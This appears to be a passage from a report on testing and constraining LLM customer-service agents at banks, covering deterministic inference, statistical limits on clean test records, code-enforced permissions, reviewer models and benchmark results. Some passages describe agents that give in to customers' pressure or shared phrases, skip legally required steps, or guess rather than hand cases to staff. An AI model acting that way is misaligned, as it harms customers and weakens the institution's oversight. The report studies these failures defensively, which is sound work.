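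Those built-in modes belong to vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its mode is still in beta. It runs on many Nvidia, AMD and Intel processors, and its developers have checked it on open-weight models including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. SGLang's mode is off by default. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that the mode also works above temperature 0, because the software can fix the seed for the random draws.

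Neither mode is fully repeatable yet. *Vosti* (2026) requires every run to produce scores that match to the last bit when the model, deployment settings, prompt and sampling state are fixed. It tested both modes while varying the batch size and how the server read the prompt, for example in one go, in pieces, or by reusing saved work from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. Both produced mismatched scores. A bank would probably reuse saved work in this way, since every conversation starts with the same instructions and manual. Mismatched scores need not change the text, but the bank cannot promise that the text will be identical.

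An institution that uses a hosted model usually cannot turn on a fully deterministic mode. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs as "(mostly) deterministic" when developers fix the seed and keep everything else the same. Each response also includes a system fingerprint, a code that helps developers notice when OpenAI has changed its systems. The page uses GPT-3.5 in its examples, so it may not describe newer models. A bank that wants exact repeatability will therefore most likely have to run an open-weight model on machines it controls. It would also have to keep the old hardware and software, because a different processor or software version may round numbers differently.

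### What repeatability leaves open

Even perfect repeatability guarantees the same output only for identical inputs, which are rare in customer service. The harness adds the current date to the text, so the same message sent on 17 March and 18 March gives the model two different inputs. Account balances and retrieved documents also change. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) points out that repeatable arithmetic does not remove this kind of variation.

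Repeatability also does not limit how an agent's decision can change when a customer rewords a request. A repeatable agent is a function *f* that gives one output for each input *x*. This places no restriction on how *f*(*x*) relates to *f*(*x*′), where *x*′ is the same request in other words. A program that cancelled a loan whenever the customer's message had an even number of letters would be perfectly repeatable, but it would be wrong about half the time, and adding one letter could reverse the result. Current models are far less arbitrary, but only experiments can establish how often a rewording changes their decisions.

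Repeatability makes a mistake easier to reproduce, but engineers still have to test the agent on many different requests to find out whether it decides correctly.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a bank runs *n* test conversations and finds no violations. The true violation rate *p* could still be above zero, because the bank may have been lucky. A short calculation gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with this result.

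The chance that one conversation is clean is 1 − *p*. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence, the bank looks for the value of *p* at which a completely clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

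*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. By the exact formula, a claim that the rate is below 0.1% requires ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 clean tests, which rounds up to 2,995. The bank could therefore run nearly 3,000 conversations without finding a violation and still be unable to rule out a rate of 0.1%, which would mean about 1,000 violations in the next million conversations.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the violation rate, at 95% confidence | Violations in a million conversations at that rate |
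|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 2,995,731 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The result is an upper limit, so the agent's true violation rate may be much lower. Even if the true rate were 0.01%, a tenth of what the bank allows, about a quarter of all test rounds would turn up at least one violation. One violation in 2,995 tests raises the upper limit to about 0.16%. If the bank corrects that case and reruns the same tests until they all pass, the formula no longer applies because the bank has adjusted the agent to fit those tests, so it needs new ones.

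An average over all conversations can also hide a weakness in one type of case. Suppose one conversation in 200 is a late request to cancel a loan. A random sample of 2,995 conversations would include only about 15 of them, and finding no violations in those 15 is compatible with a violation rate of up to 18% for late requests. If the bank cares about that rule, it has to test late requests separately. It also needs a separate limit for over-refusals, because an agent that refused every request would never cancel a loan too late.

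This calculation assumes that the people or software grading the tests notice every violation. If they miss half, the true limit is twice as high. The calculation also makes three assumptions about the tests, and a deployed agent can easily break any of them.

**Independent cases.** Testers often write a few scripts and generate many variations of each. Suppose a bank has 30 scripts with 100 rewordings of each, or 3,000 tests. If the agent always handles the rewordings of a script in the same way, the bank has only 30 independent results, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Violations among real customers cluster too. A faulty passage in one document can mislead everyone who asks about that subject, and customers can share a phrase that gets the agent to make exceptions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that failure counts from systems in use can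 vary more than simple models predict. A month with few violations may therefore be a poor guide to the next one.

**The limit holds only for the kind of conversation that the bank tested.** If every test customer accepted a refusal politely, the tests provide no evidence about customers who argue. If such customers make up 5% of live traffic, then in the worst case the agent gives in to all of them and the limit for the whole service rises from 0.1% to about 5.1%. People who deliberately look for a phrase that works are even harder to cover, because they change their approach whenever the agent refuses. Pan and colleagues therefore want every claim about reliability to include a definition of failure and an *operational envelope*, which describes the users, inputs, tools and hostile conditions the claim covers.

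**An unchanged configuration.** If a bank changes the agent's instructions after 2,995 tests without a failure, its customers will use a different agent from the one it tested. Both Pan et al. and Payzun et al. recommend retesting whatever the change affects. With a hosted model, the bank may not know that something has changed. Even when the bank makes the change itself, running thousands of new conversations after each edit to a help article is expensive, so it may be tempted to keep quoting the old figure.

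### Rules that code can enforce

For some rules, such as the 14-day withdrawal window, a bank can do better than testing, because it can remove the agent's ability to break them.

In this design, the model can request a cancellation but cannot carry one out. It calls `process_withdrawal` with only the contract number. Ordinary code on the bank's server then checks that the contract belongs to the logged-in customer, calculates the deadline from the dates in the database, and compares it with the server's clock. If the deadline has passed, the code leaves the loan unchanged and returns an error. No other program that the agent can reach has permission to cancel a loan.

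Neither the model's output nor the customer's arguments can change the stored dates or the clock. The loan signed on 3 March, with papers received the same day, stays in force on 18 March whatever the model outputs. The bank does not have to estimate how often the agent breaks this rule, because no output can break it. The guarantee also holds under a new model or new instructions, provided the code and the permissions stay the same.

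Small design choices can undo this. If the model supplied the signing date itself, a misread date would pass the check. Some providers can force a tool call to follow a set format, but that only ensures that the date field contains a date, not that the date is correct. The bank also has to find every other route to the same result. If the agent has a general tool for editing contracts, it might be able to end a late customer's loan without calling `process_withdrawal`.

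Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as one would for a junior employee, while restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program. They argue that instructions alone are not enough and that the institution has to turn the agent's operating procedure into permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive.

### Letting the agent vary inside fixed limits

Mandl and colleagues developed a general version of this design in October 2026. They focus on which differences between runs survive into later steps of the process, and think it is a mistake to begin by asking whether two runs produce the same output.

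In their model, a process starts from an accepted state, such as the current record of a loan. The agent then works in a *controlled variation space*, where it may search, reason and call tools in a different order each time. Nothing it produces there counts as official. At the end, an *exit check* compares the result with conditions that the institution fixed beforehand and the agent cannot edit. If the result passes, it becomes the new official state; otherwise the old state remains in place.

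The institution also has to decide which properties of a result matter. Mandl and colleagues write *π*(*y*) for the relevant properties of a result *y*, and treat two results *y* and *y*′ as equivalent if *π*(*y*) = *π*(*y*′). For a loan withdrawal, *π* might include the contract number and the action but not the wording of the reply. Two customers who try to withdraw too late could then have quite different conversations but equivalent results, because both loans remain in force.

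Mandl and colleagues give an imagined example from software development, in which a coding agent has to make a payment system reject invalid bank account numbers. In one run, the agent writes the validation code itself and passes all the tests, and the exit check accepts the change. In another, it uses an outside software library that is not on the approved list, so the exit check rejects the change even though it may work. In a third, it produces different code with the same relevant properties as the accepted version, and the exit check accepts that too. Mandl and colleagues have not tested the approach, and applying it to customer service is a further step. Experiments with policy gates, which check an agent's actions against the rules, are better evidence of how well such limits work.

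The timing of the check matters when an action reaches outside the bank's systems. A database can hold back a change until the check is complete, but money sent to another bank may be hard to recover. Mandl and colleagues sort tasks by how easily someone can check the result and how easily they can reverse it. If both are easy, an automatic check is enough. If an action is easy to check but irreversible, it must be checked before it takes effect. If it is irreversible and hard to check, they recommend requiring human approval or not using a language model.

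An exit check can also allow more than one outcome, because it can block forbidden actions but cannot make the agent take a required one. On day 13, the code permits the agent to cancel the loan or do nothing. One customer might get the cancellation while another with an identical loan is mistakenly refused, and the code would not catch the error because the second conversation never reached it.

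A developer cannot always close this gap by forcing the model to call a tool that checks whether the customer may withdraw. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the company's newest models reject requests that force a tool call, so the developer has to ask for the call in the instructions and rely on the model to comply. It is safer for the harness to look up the deadline and add it to the model's input. The model still has to recognise that "I've changed my mind about the money" is a request to withdraw. A "Cancel my loan" button next to the chat, like those in older scripted chatbots, avoids that problem for customers who use it.

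### Why most free text is out of reach

The code that guards the loan works because it ignores the model's wording. A rule about what the agent may say cannot do that.

Suppose a bank forbids its agent to promise that a loan application will succeed. A filter that blocks the phrase "you are guaranteed approval" would miss "I can't see any reason they would turn you down", which breaks the rule. It would also block "I can't say that you are guaranteed approval", which the rule allows. Blocking more phrases helps a little, but nobody can list every reply that would mislead a customer, because a reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10<sup>500</sup> forms.

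Code can reliably check some features of a reply, such as whether it includes a required paragraph or whether an interest rate matches the database. It can also write part of the reply. After a blocked withdrawal, the harness could send a fixed message that gives the deadline and mentions early repayment, so that every late customer learns of the option. But if the model adds its own message, it might still tell the customer that the loan is cancelled. To rule that out, the bank would have to restrict the model to approved messages at that point. This would guarantee approved wording, but the model could still choose the wrong message.

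The bank can also have a second model check each reply before it is sent. This may catch many violations, but the second model also makes mistakes, so the bank must still estimate how often violations get through. Mandl and colleagues leave open the question of when such a check is reliable. The bank cannot simply multiply the two models' error rates. If the agent breaks a rule in 1 reply out of 1,000 and the checker misses 1 violation in 10, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000 only if the checker does no worse on the agent's actual violations than on those used to test it. Pan and colleagues cite research finding that agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same cases.

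### Errors in turning policy into code

Where code can enforce a rule, it enforces the rule the programmer wrote, which may differ from the one the institution meant. Even for the 14-day window, the programmer must decide whether the count begins on the day of signing or the day after, and which time zone applies. A customer might write at 23:58 on the last day and the tool might run at 00:03, so the programmer must also decide which of those times counts.

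Mandl and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own design. In their example, nobody specified whether the payment system should accept account numbers written in lower case, so two versions of the code can pass every condition and still treat the same customer differently. The exit check cannot make up for an important property that the institution failed to specify. Mandl and colleagues offer no general method for deriving the right properties from written requirements.

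A mistake in code is also more uniform than a mistake by a model. A model that fails to apply the exception for late papers in 2% of cases harms a few customers, while code that does not check the arrival date turns away every customer who depends on it. But the bank can test code much more thoroughly. A few dozen cases on either side of each deadline, with and without each exception, would expose most errors in a date rule, and the results would stay valid until someone changed the code. These tests would not detect a wrong date in the database.

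Some policies contain terms that no programmer can turn into a calculation. If staff may accept a late withdrawal "in exceptional circumstances", the code can leave exceptions out, which makes it stricter than the policy, or pass those requests to an employee. The second choice follows the policy more closely, but two employees may decide the same case differently.

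## Experiments that repeat or reword the same request

Code can enforce a withdrawal deadline, but the agent still has to recognise that a customer is asking to withdraw, find the right loan and call the right tool. Only experiments can establish how reliably it does this. The simplest experiments give an agent the same task several times and count the successes. Others reword the request without changing its facts.

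### Scoring repeated attempts

An average success rate does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or at random, and the difference matters a great deal to customers. For example, two agents might each handle 90% of test requests correctly. The steady agent always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, such as every request about a joint account, and always succeeds on the others. The erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing on any task, on each attempt.

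A measure called *pass^k* separates them. It comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, and it gives the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the chance of success on task *t* and there are *T* tasks,

pass^*k* = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *p<sub>t</sub><sup>k</sup>*.

The more common *pass@k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. This suits a programmer who can discard bad drafts, but a bank's customer usually gets one attempt and has to accept the result.

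*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a second measure, *outcome consistency*, which is the average of (2*p<sub>t</sub>* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's success rate on task *t*. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
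| Success on a single attempt | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| At least one success in eight attempts (pass@8) | 0.90 | Over 0.9999 |
| Success on all eight attempts (pass^8) | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The steady agent is easier to manage. Once the bank discovers the problem with joint accounts, it can send those requests to staff. Until then, every customer with a joint account gets the wrong result. The erratic agent spreads its failures across all customers, and each time a tester runs through the set of tasks, different ones fail.

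If an agent's outcome consistency is *C*, the probability that one of two attempts at the same task succeeds and the other fails is (1 − *C*)/2, which is 18% for the erratic agent.

Even an agent that fails every task scores a perfect 1.0 on this measure. Because the measure records only whether each attempt succeeds or fails, an agent that wrongly refuses a customer on Monday and cancels the wrong loan on Tuesday also counts as consistent.

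Using few attempts also tends to overstate an agent's consistency, because an agent that varies may happen to produce the same result each time. If testers estimate each *p<sub>t</sub>* from *K* attempts, the expected score is *C* + (1 − *C*)/*K*. The erratic agent would score about 0.71 with five attempts and 0.76 with three, although its true value is 0.64.

*Build for reliability*, from The Working Prototype, reports that when τ-bench appeared, the best agents succeeded on fewer than half of its shop tasks in a single run and on fewer than a quarter in all eight runs. If the agents had had a 50% chance of success on every task, they would have succeeded eight times in a row only 0.4% of the time. A result near a quarter therefore means that they handled some tasks almost every time and had trouble with the rest.

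### Fifteen models, run five times

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and running code. In the airline tasks from τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used only 26 of these 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

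The researchers ran each model on each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. They calculated twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. Their overall reliability score averages the first three groups and excludes safety, because an average can hide a rare but disastrous error.

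Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose much less, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low throughout, and the newest models were not dependably better than older ones on both benchmarks.

Part of this gap comes from how consistency is measured. An agent that fails nearly every task is consistent. As it improves, it begins to succeed on some attempts at tasks it used to fail every time, so its outcome consistency falls even though no customer is worse off. Two pages of Princeton's published airline results illustrate this. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* lists an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76 for a small Anthropic model from March 2024. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* lists 60.3% and 0.80 for an OpenAI model from December 2025.

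These percentages fit three attempts at each of the 26 tasks instead of five. On that assumption, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks and GPT-5.2 on six, so they were about equally consistent. But Claude 3 Haiku failed all three attempts on at least 16 tasks, while GPT-5.2 succeeded in all three on 12 or 13. Two attempts by GPT-5.2 at the same task ended differently about 15% of the time. That rate is high for a service that issues refunds, although 26 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

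The AI data company Toloka later tested 18 newer models, running each five times on routine office tasks. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, succeeding on all five attempts for 52% of tasks. Several other GPT and Claude models scored in the high 40s, and three models were close to zero. Even under Toloka's most generous scoring, GPT-5.5 scored only about 60%. Most of its failures therefore seem to repeat across attempts, so a bank can at least find them by testing. Toloka has a commercial interest in showing that models need more work, and an office benchmark is weak evidence of how hard a particular bank's requests are.

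Rabanser and colleagues also compared the steps that agents took across runs and found that the models chose similar actions but often performed them in a different order. In a bank, the order can determine whether the agent broke a rule. For example, an agent that reads out a balance before checking the customer's identity has disclosed it to someone whose identity it has not verified. τ-bench would not detect this error, because it measures success by comparing the final database with the expected one, and the order of these two steps does not change the database.

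### Asking the agent how sure it is

An institution could tolerate some inconsistency if the agent could flag the cases it was likely to get wrong, because staff could handle those. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by asking each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task.

On the airline tasks, every model was badly overconfident. For most of them, setting aside low-confidence cases improved accuracy no more than setting aside cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Princeton gives GPT-5.2 a score of 0.57 for how well its confidence separated its successes from its failures, where guessing would score 0.5.

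Running the agent twice may work better. The harness could hold back the action, compare the two proposed results and send the case to an employee if they differ. If the erratic agent's failures are independent, 81% of cases would be right both times and 18% would go to an employee. At most 1% would go wrong unnoticed, down from 10%. Running the steady agent twice wouldn't help, because both attempts would fail in the same way.

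### Changing the wording

For the rewording test, Rabanser and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, write five versions of each task in the style of people typing quickly. The versions included typos, abbreviations, missing articles and self-corrections such as "I mean...", but had to preserve every fact. In the airline tasks, a language model played the customer and was instructed to keep writing in the same style for the rest of the conversation.

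Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the reworded airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few sensible sequences of tool calls to choose from, so a slight misreading can do only limited damage. An agent that misreads a research question may spend many steps on the wrong line of inquiry. The models handled failing tools and timeouts better than casual wording.

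GPT-5.2's accuracy fell moderately on the reworded airline tasks, from about 60% to 53%, or 87% of its original accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku had a perfect score for robustness to rewording, but that means only that its accuracy did not fall below the original 20.5%.

The score is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1, so gains and losses cancel out. If a rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed, the score would be perfect even though 20 customers would have had a different outcome.

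A bank that wants to know whether wording changes its decisions has to compare them case by case and allow for the variation that occurs without any rewording. GPT-5.2 disagrees with itself about 15% of the time when given the same request twice, so a rewording that produces 15% disagreement has had no measurable effect.

### Output drift in financial tasks

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) used a stricter test, counting repeated answers as consistent only if their text was identical. They gave five models three financial tasks: answering questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase from retrieved passages, writing client summaries in a fixed format with a set disclaimer, and turning plain-English questions into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs.

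| Model | Report questions, temperature 0 | Report questions, temperature 0.2 | Database queries, temperature 0 | Client summaries, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 25% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

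The number in most of the model names is the model's size in billions of *parameters*, the values set during training. At temperature 0, the two smallest models produced identical text every time, while the largest did so in 2 of 16 runs. The study's abstract gives a range of 25–75% for report questions at temperature 0.2, but its detailed results range from 12.5% to 87.5%.

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that institutions should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for all regulated tasks, and they label the 120-billion-parameter model "non-compliant". They argue that inconsistency at that scale is a property of the model's architecture. Their data do not support such a broad conclusion.

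Sixteen runs are enough to show that GPT-OSS-120B, as tested, behaved differently from the two small models, but not that the small models never vary. By the calculation used earlier for clean tests, 16 matches out of 16 are compatible with up to 17% of answers differing. Results from so few runs can also vary widely. On report questions at temperature 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B gave identical answers in 56% of runs when it handled one request at a time, 94% with four at once and 56% with sixteen.

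The number of models is a bigger problem than the number of runs. The study's conclusions about models of 120 billion parameters all come from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and more runs of it would not show whether other models of that size behave the same way. It also differs from the small models in more than size. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, and it writes out reasoning before it answers. Any of these differences could have affected the results, as could the way IBM's cloud service ran the model.

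Large size alone does not rule out repeatable output. Qwen3-235B is almost twice as large as GPT-OSS-120B, yet its answers became identical once Thinking Machines Lab changed the server's arithmetic. This is direct evidence against the architectural explanation, though large models may be more sensitive to rounding under ordinary serving.

Khatchadourian and Franco work at IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two models they recommend. Their affiliation does not invalidate the measurements, but a bank would want someone else to repeat them with several models of each size.

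Rabanser and colleagues offer some independent support for the advice. They found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and switches between them. But robustness and safety generally improved with size. Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that "determinism controls randomness, not truthfulness", and a small model that misreads the same kind of request every time would pass their test.

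Their result on database queries is more useful to a bank. Four of the five models wrote identical queries every time, even at temperature 0.2. A query has few correct forms, whereas an answer about an annual report can be worded in many ways. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues found that casual wording did less harm to airline agents than to research agents. An institution that wants repeatable decisions may therefore do better to narrow what the agent has to produce, for example to a tool name and a contract number, than to choose a smaller model. The surrounding message can vary, since no regulator examined here demands identical prose.

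### Easy questions with close variants

A newer experiment, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), combines repetition and variation. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, following a formatting instruction or adding up money. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

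The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across a whole family of questions, these five averaged 86%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. All five got at least one correct answer in every family, so they had the necessary ability but did not always apply it.

Some of this fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors at random, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a customer's case, which may require the agent to read a date, count days, notice an exception and pick a tool. If the agent gets each of these four easy steps right 97% of the time, roughly one case in nine will contain a mistake.

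These percentages are not error rates for ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 had failed it in four tries and a failure would look absurd to a human reader. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with them than with text. A bank whose agent reads only typed messages should therefore expect to do better. The result is more relevant to an insurer that lets customers send photographs of damage.

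### Longer tasks and conversations

Humanity's First Exam tests one answer at a time, but a customer may discuss several matters in one conversation. An agent that handled each turn correctly 99% of the time and never recovered from a mistake would get through 20 turns without error 82% of the time. The actual figure could be higher or lower, because real agents sometimes correct their mistakes and sometimes build on them.

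GAIA provides some evidence on longer work because its tasks come in three levels, from one or two steps to six or more. Rabanser and colleagues found that every model was less accurate on the harder levels. Outcome consistency fell for some models and rose for others, probably because the latter failed the hard tasks every time. Computation use also became less predictable, which matters to an institution that pays by the token.

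Conversation length is different from task length. In early 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long exchanges had produced invented facts and hostile messages. Those models are now old, but a bank can cheaply test its own agent for the same weakness. A simulated customer could ask to withdraw from a loan in the second message of one conversation and in the fortieth message of another, after a long discussion of mortgages and lost cards. The agent should make the same decision both times, since the account and the rule would be the same.

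### Testing whether similar customers get the same treatment

Rewording tests don't change who appears to be writing the request. To test whether an agent treats customers differently, a bank can build matched pairs of conversations with the same loan, dates and request, changing only the customer's name, language or dialect.

Random errors in these experiments are easy to misread as discrimination. Suppose an agent grants 90% of valid withdrawal requests and refuses the rest at random, regardless of the customer's name. Given 1,000 matched pairs, it would still treat the two customers differently in about 180 of them. A journalist or a lawyer could pick out dozens of pairs in which only the customer with the foreign-sounding name was refused.

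Differences that mostly favor one group suggest bias. With no bias, each group would get the worse decision in about 90 of the 180 pairs, give or take 13. If one group got the worse decision in 120 pairs and the other in 60, chance would be a very poor explanation, and the gap in approval rates would be 6 percentage points. A gap smaller than about 2.6 points could not be distinguished from chance.

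Consistent decisions make unfairness easier to detect. If an agent granted 99% of valid requests, its two decisions would differ in only about 20 pairs, so the same test could detect a gap of about 0.9 points.

Language and dialect are harder to test than names, because changing them also changes the words. If customers who write in a regional dialect get worse results, the agent may be reacting to the dialect or to one unfamiliar phrase. The bank would need several versions of each request in both the dialect and the standard language. A translator would also have to keep "withdraw" and "repay early" distinct, since they are different legal rights.

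In the Princeton study, GPT-5.2 handled casually worded messages, with typos and missing articles, somewhat worse. People who type in a hurry, have little schooling or are writing in a second language may all send messages like these. But GPT-4o produced the study's messages by imitating informal typing in general, so they only partly represent how these people write, and the experiment did not compare groups of real people.

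A fair comparison also has to cover the help given alongside a decision, such as a mention of early repayment. Counting tool calls would miss differences in that help, so a person or a second model has to read the replies.

### What live customers do that test customers do not

In the Princeton study, every reworded request had to contain all the facts of the original, but real customers leave things out. Someone whose loan papers arrived three days late may not mention the date because they don't know it matters. The agent must then ask for the date or look it up to reach the right decision. A perfect score on complete requests doesn't show whether an agent would do that.

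Laboratory scoring can also penalise good judgement. Pan and colleagues argue that an agent behaves reliably if it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. In τ-bench, an agent that hands over a case fails unless the database it leaves matches the expected final one. A bank that selected agents by pass^k on such tasks might choose one that guesses instead of handing over cases it is unsure about.

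Benchmarks usually weight every task equally, but some requests are more common than others in live traffic. If joint accounts make up 10% of the test tasks but only 1% of real requests, the steady agent's failure rate would be 10% on the benchmark and 1% in service. The rate would be far higher at a branch that mostly serves married couples.

A tester restores the database after each attempt so that every run starts from the same point, and then reports an average. A live customer who is refused can open a new chat and ask again. If an agent wrongly cancels a late loan in 2% of conversations, a customer who starts ten separate conversations has an 18% chance of getting the exception at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. Repeated test runs can estimate the 2% rate, but the bank can learn how many customers keep asking only from its own records.

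## Experiments on following an institution's rules

Tests that check only the final state of an account, such as τ-bench, don't detect when an agent breaks a rule about procedure, for example by leaving out a legally required notice. Some experimenters have therefore graded the steps as well as the result, and others have tested controls that keep agents to the required steps.

### Right result, wrong procedure

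*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) graded results and procedure separately. The benchmark has 120 customer-service tasks, 20 each in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The agent talks with a customer played by a language model, looks up records and prepares a draft, such as a payment dispute. Once the customer confirms the draft, ordinary software submits it.

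In one banking task, a customer reports an error orally to a bank that requires written confirmation. Under Regulation E, the American rule on electronic payments, the bank must tell the customer about this requirement and give the address to write to. An agent that doesn't pass on this information has not followed the procedure, even if it files the same dispute as an agent that does.

The researchers turned duties like this into 53 *rule cards*. Each card cites a source and sets out when the duty applies, what the agent must do and what evidence in the record would prove it did. For the written-confirmation notice, the evidence is a message that gives the requirement and the address before the agent asks the customer to confirm the draft. Code checks the order of events, the agent's permissions and whether the submitted details match the ones the customer confirmed. For requirements that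 depend on meaning, such as a ban on misleading promises, a model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the record against a checklist. The whole procedure counts as failed if any item fails.

Seven models attempted every task once, for a total of 840 runs. They reached the right result in 582 runs (69.3%) but did so while following the procedure in only 116 (13.8%), so 80.1% of the right results came from runs with a procedural failure. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both reached the right result in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 also followed the procedure in 21.7% of runs, compared with 13.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Only six of the 21 differences between pairs of models were statistically significant, so the results are a poor basis for choosing a model.

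The gap was widest in banking, where agents got the right result 94.3% of the time but passed both checks 5.7% of the time. In healthcare they passed both checks 2.1% of the time, but the gap was smaller because they rarely completed the task.

These figures depend heavily on the model judge, which alone flagged 329 of the 466 hidden failures. A software engineer labelled 120 conversations to check the judge, and the judge's verdicts matched 106 of the labels (88.3%). The engineer agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 failing verdicts but only 23 of its 33 passing ones. The judge was therefore slightly too lenient on these conversations, which suggests that excessive strictness did not cause the low pass rate. However, the researchers had used the same conversations to refine the judge, so its accuracy on new ones may be lower. When they replaced it with GPT-6 Astra on 720 of the runs, the two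 judges led to the same verdict on procedure in 92.2% of cases, although both models could misread a conversation in the same way.

An agent can also fail in CXBench without breaking the law. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the researchers had translated the legal texts, and some requirements come from companies' own workflows. For example, the insurance agent must read a summary of the policy before it checks whether the caller may report a claim. Agents broke this rule in 47 of the hidden failures, but the regulations the benchmark cites do not require that order.

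### Letting the agent submit its own work

Yu and colleagues also tested what happens when the agent, instead of the software, submits the draft. GPT-5.4's rate of passing both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, mostly because the grader still applied a rule that agents must never submit anything. When the researchers removed all the checks on submission, the rate rose to 18.3%. With 120 tasks, that is too close to 20.8% to establish a difference.

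The removed checks included some that a bank would want to keep, such as whether the customer had confirmed the draft and whether the agent had submitted what the customer confirmed. With only the ban on submitting removed, 9 of the 120 runs passed. With every submission check removed, 22 (18.3%) passed. Some of the 13 runs that passed only without these checks may have failed them because the agent skipped the confirmation or changed a detail, though the model judge may also have continued to penalise the act of submitting. The 18.3% pass rate therefore does not show that an agent that can submit is as safe as software that makes both mistakes impossible by waiting for a matching confirmation.

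### The same model in five harnesses

CXBench compares models inside one harness. Huyut did the reverse in the simulated retail bank described earlier, by putting each of four open-weight models into five harnesses:

- **Case file:** the bank's software does every lookup in advance, and the model returns one list of actions and a message.
- **Tool loop:** the model calls one tool at a time, with the full manual in its input.
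- **Search:** the same loop, but the model has to search for the relevant parts of the manual.
- **Long history:** the tool loop with eighty harmless entries about the customer added.
- **Reviewer:** the tool loop with a second copy of the same model that approves or blocks each message and each action that would change a record.

Huyut wrote 39 situations in two wordings each, with and without pressure, for a total of 156 cases. In the pressure versions, the customer is in a hurry and threatens to move to another bank, and the assistant's instructions include a statement that the bank evaluates it on satisfaction and sales. Running the cases across all the models and harnesses produced 3,120 conversations, which code scored from the action log and the messages. A case counted as correct if it had no violation or over-refusal. Huyut changed the tasks once after a pilot, but fixed the hypotheses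 and tests before running anything, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

| Correct cases in each harness | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Gemma-4-31B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case file | 88.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 93.6% | 90.5% |
| Tool loop | 84.6% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 92.3% | 88.8% |
| Search | 89.7% | 87.8% | 82.1% | 89.7% | 87.3% |
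| Long history | 85.9% | 87.8% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Reviewer | 92.9% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 92.3% | 92.1% |
| Best minus worst | 8.3 points | 1.9 points | 11.5 points | 3.8 points | 4.8 points |

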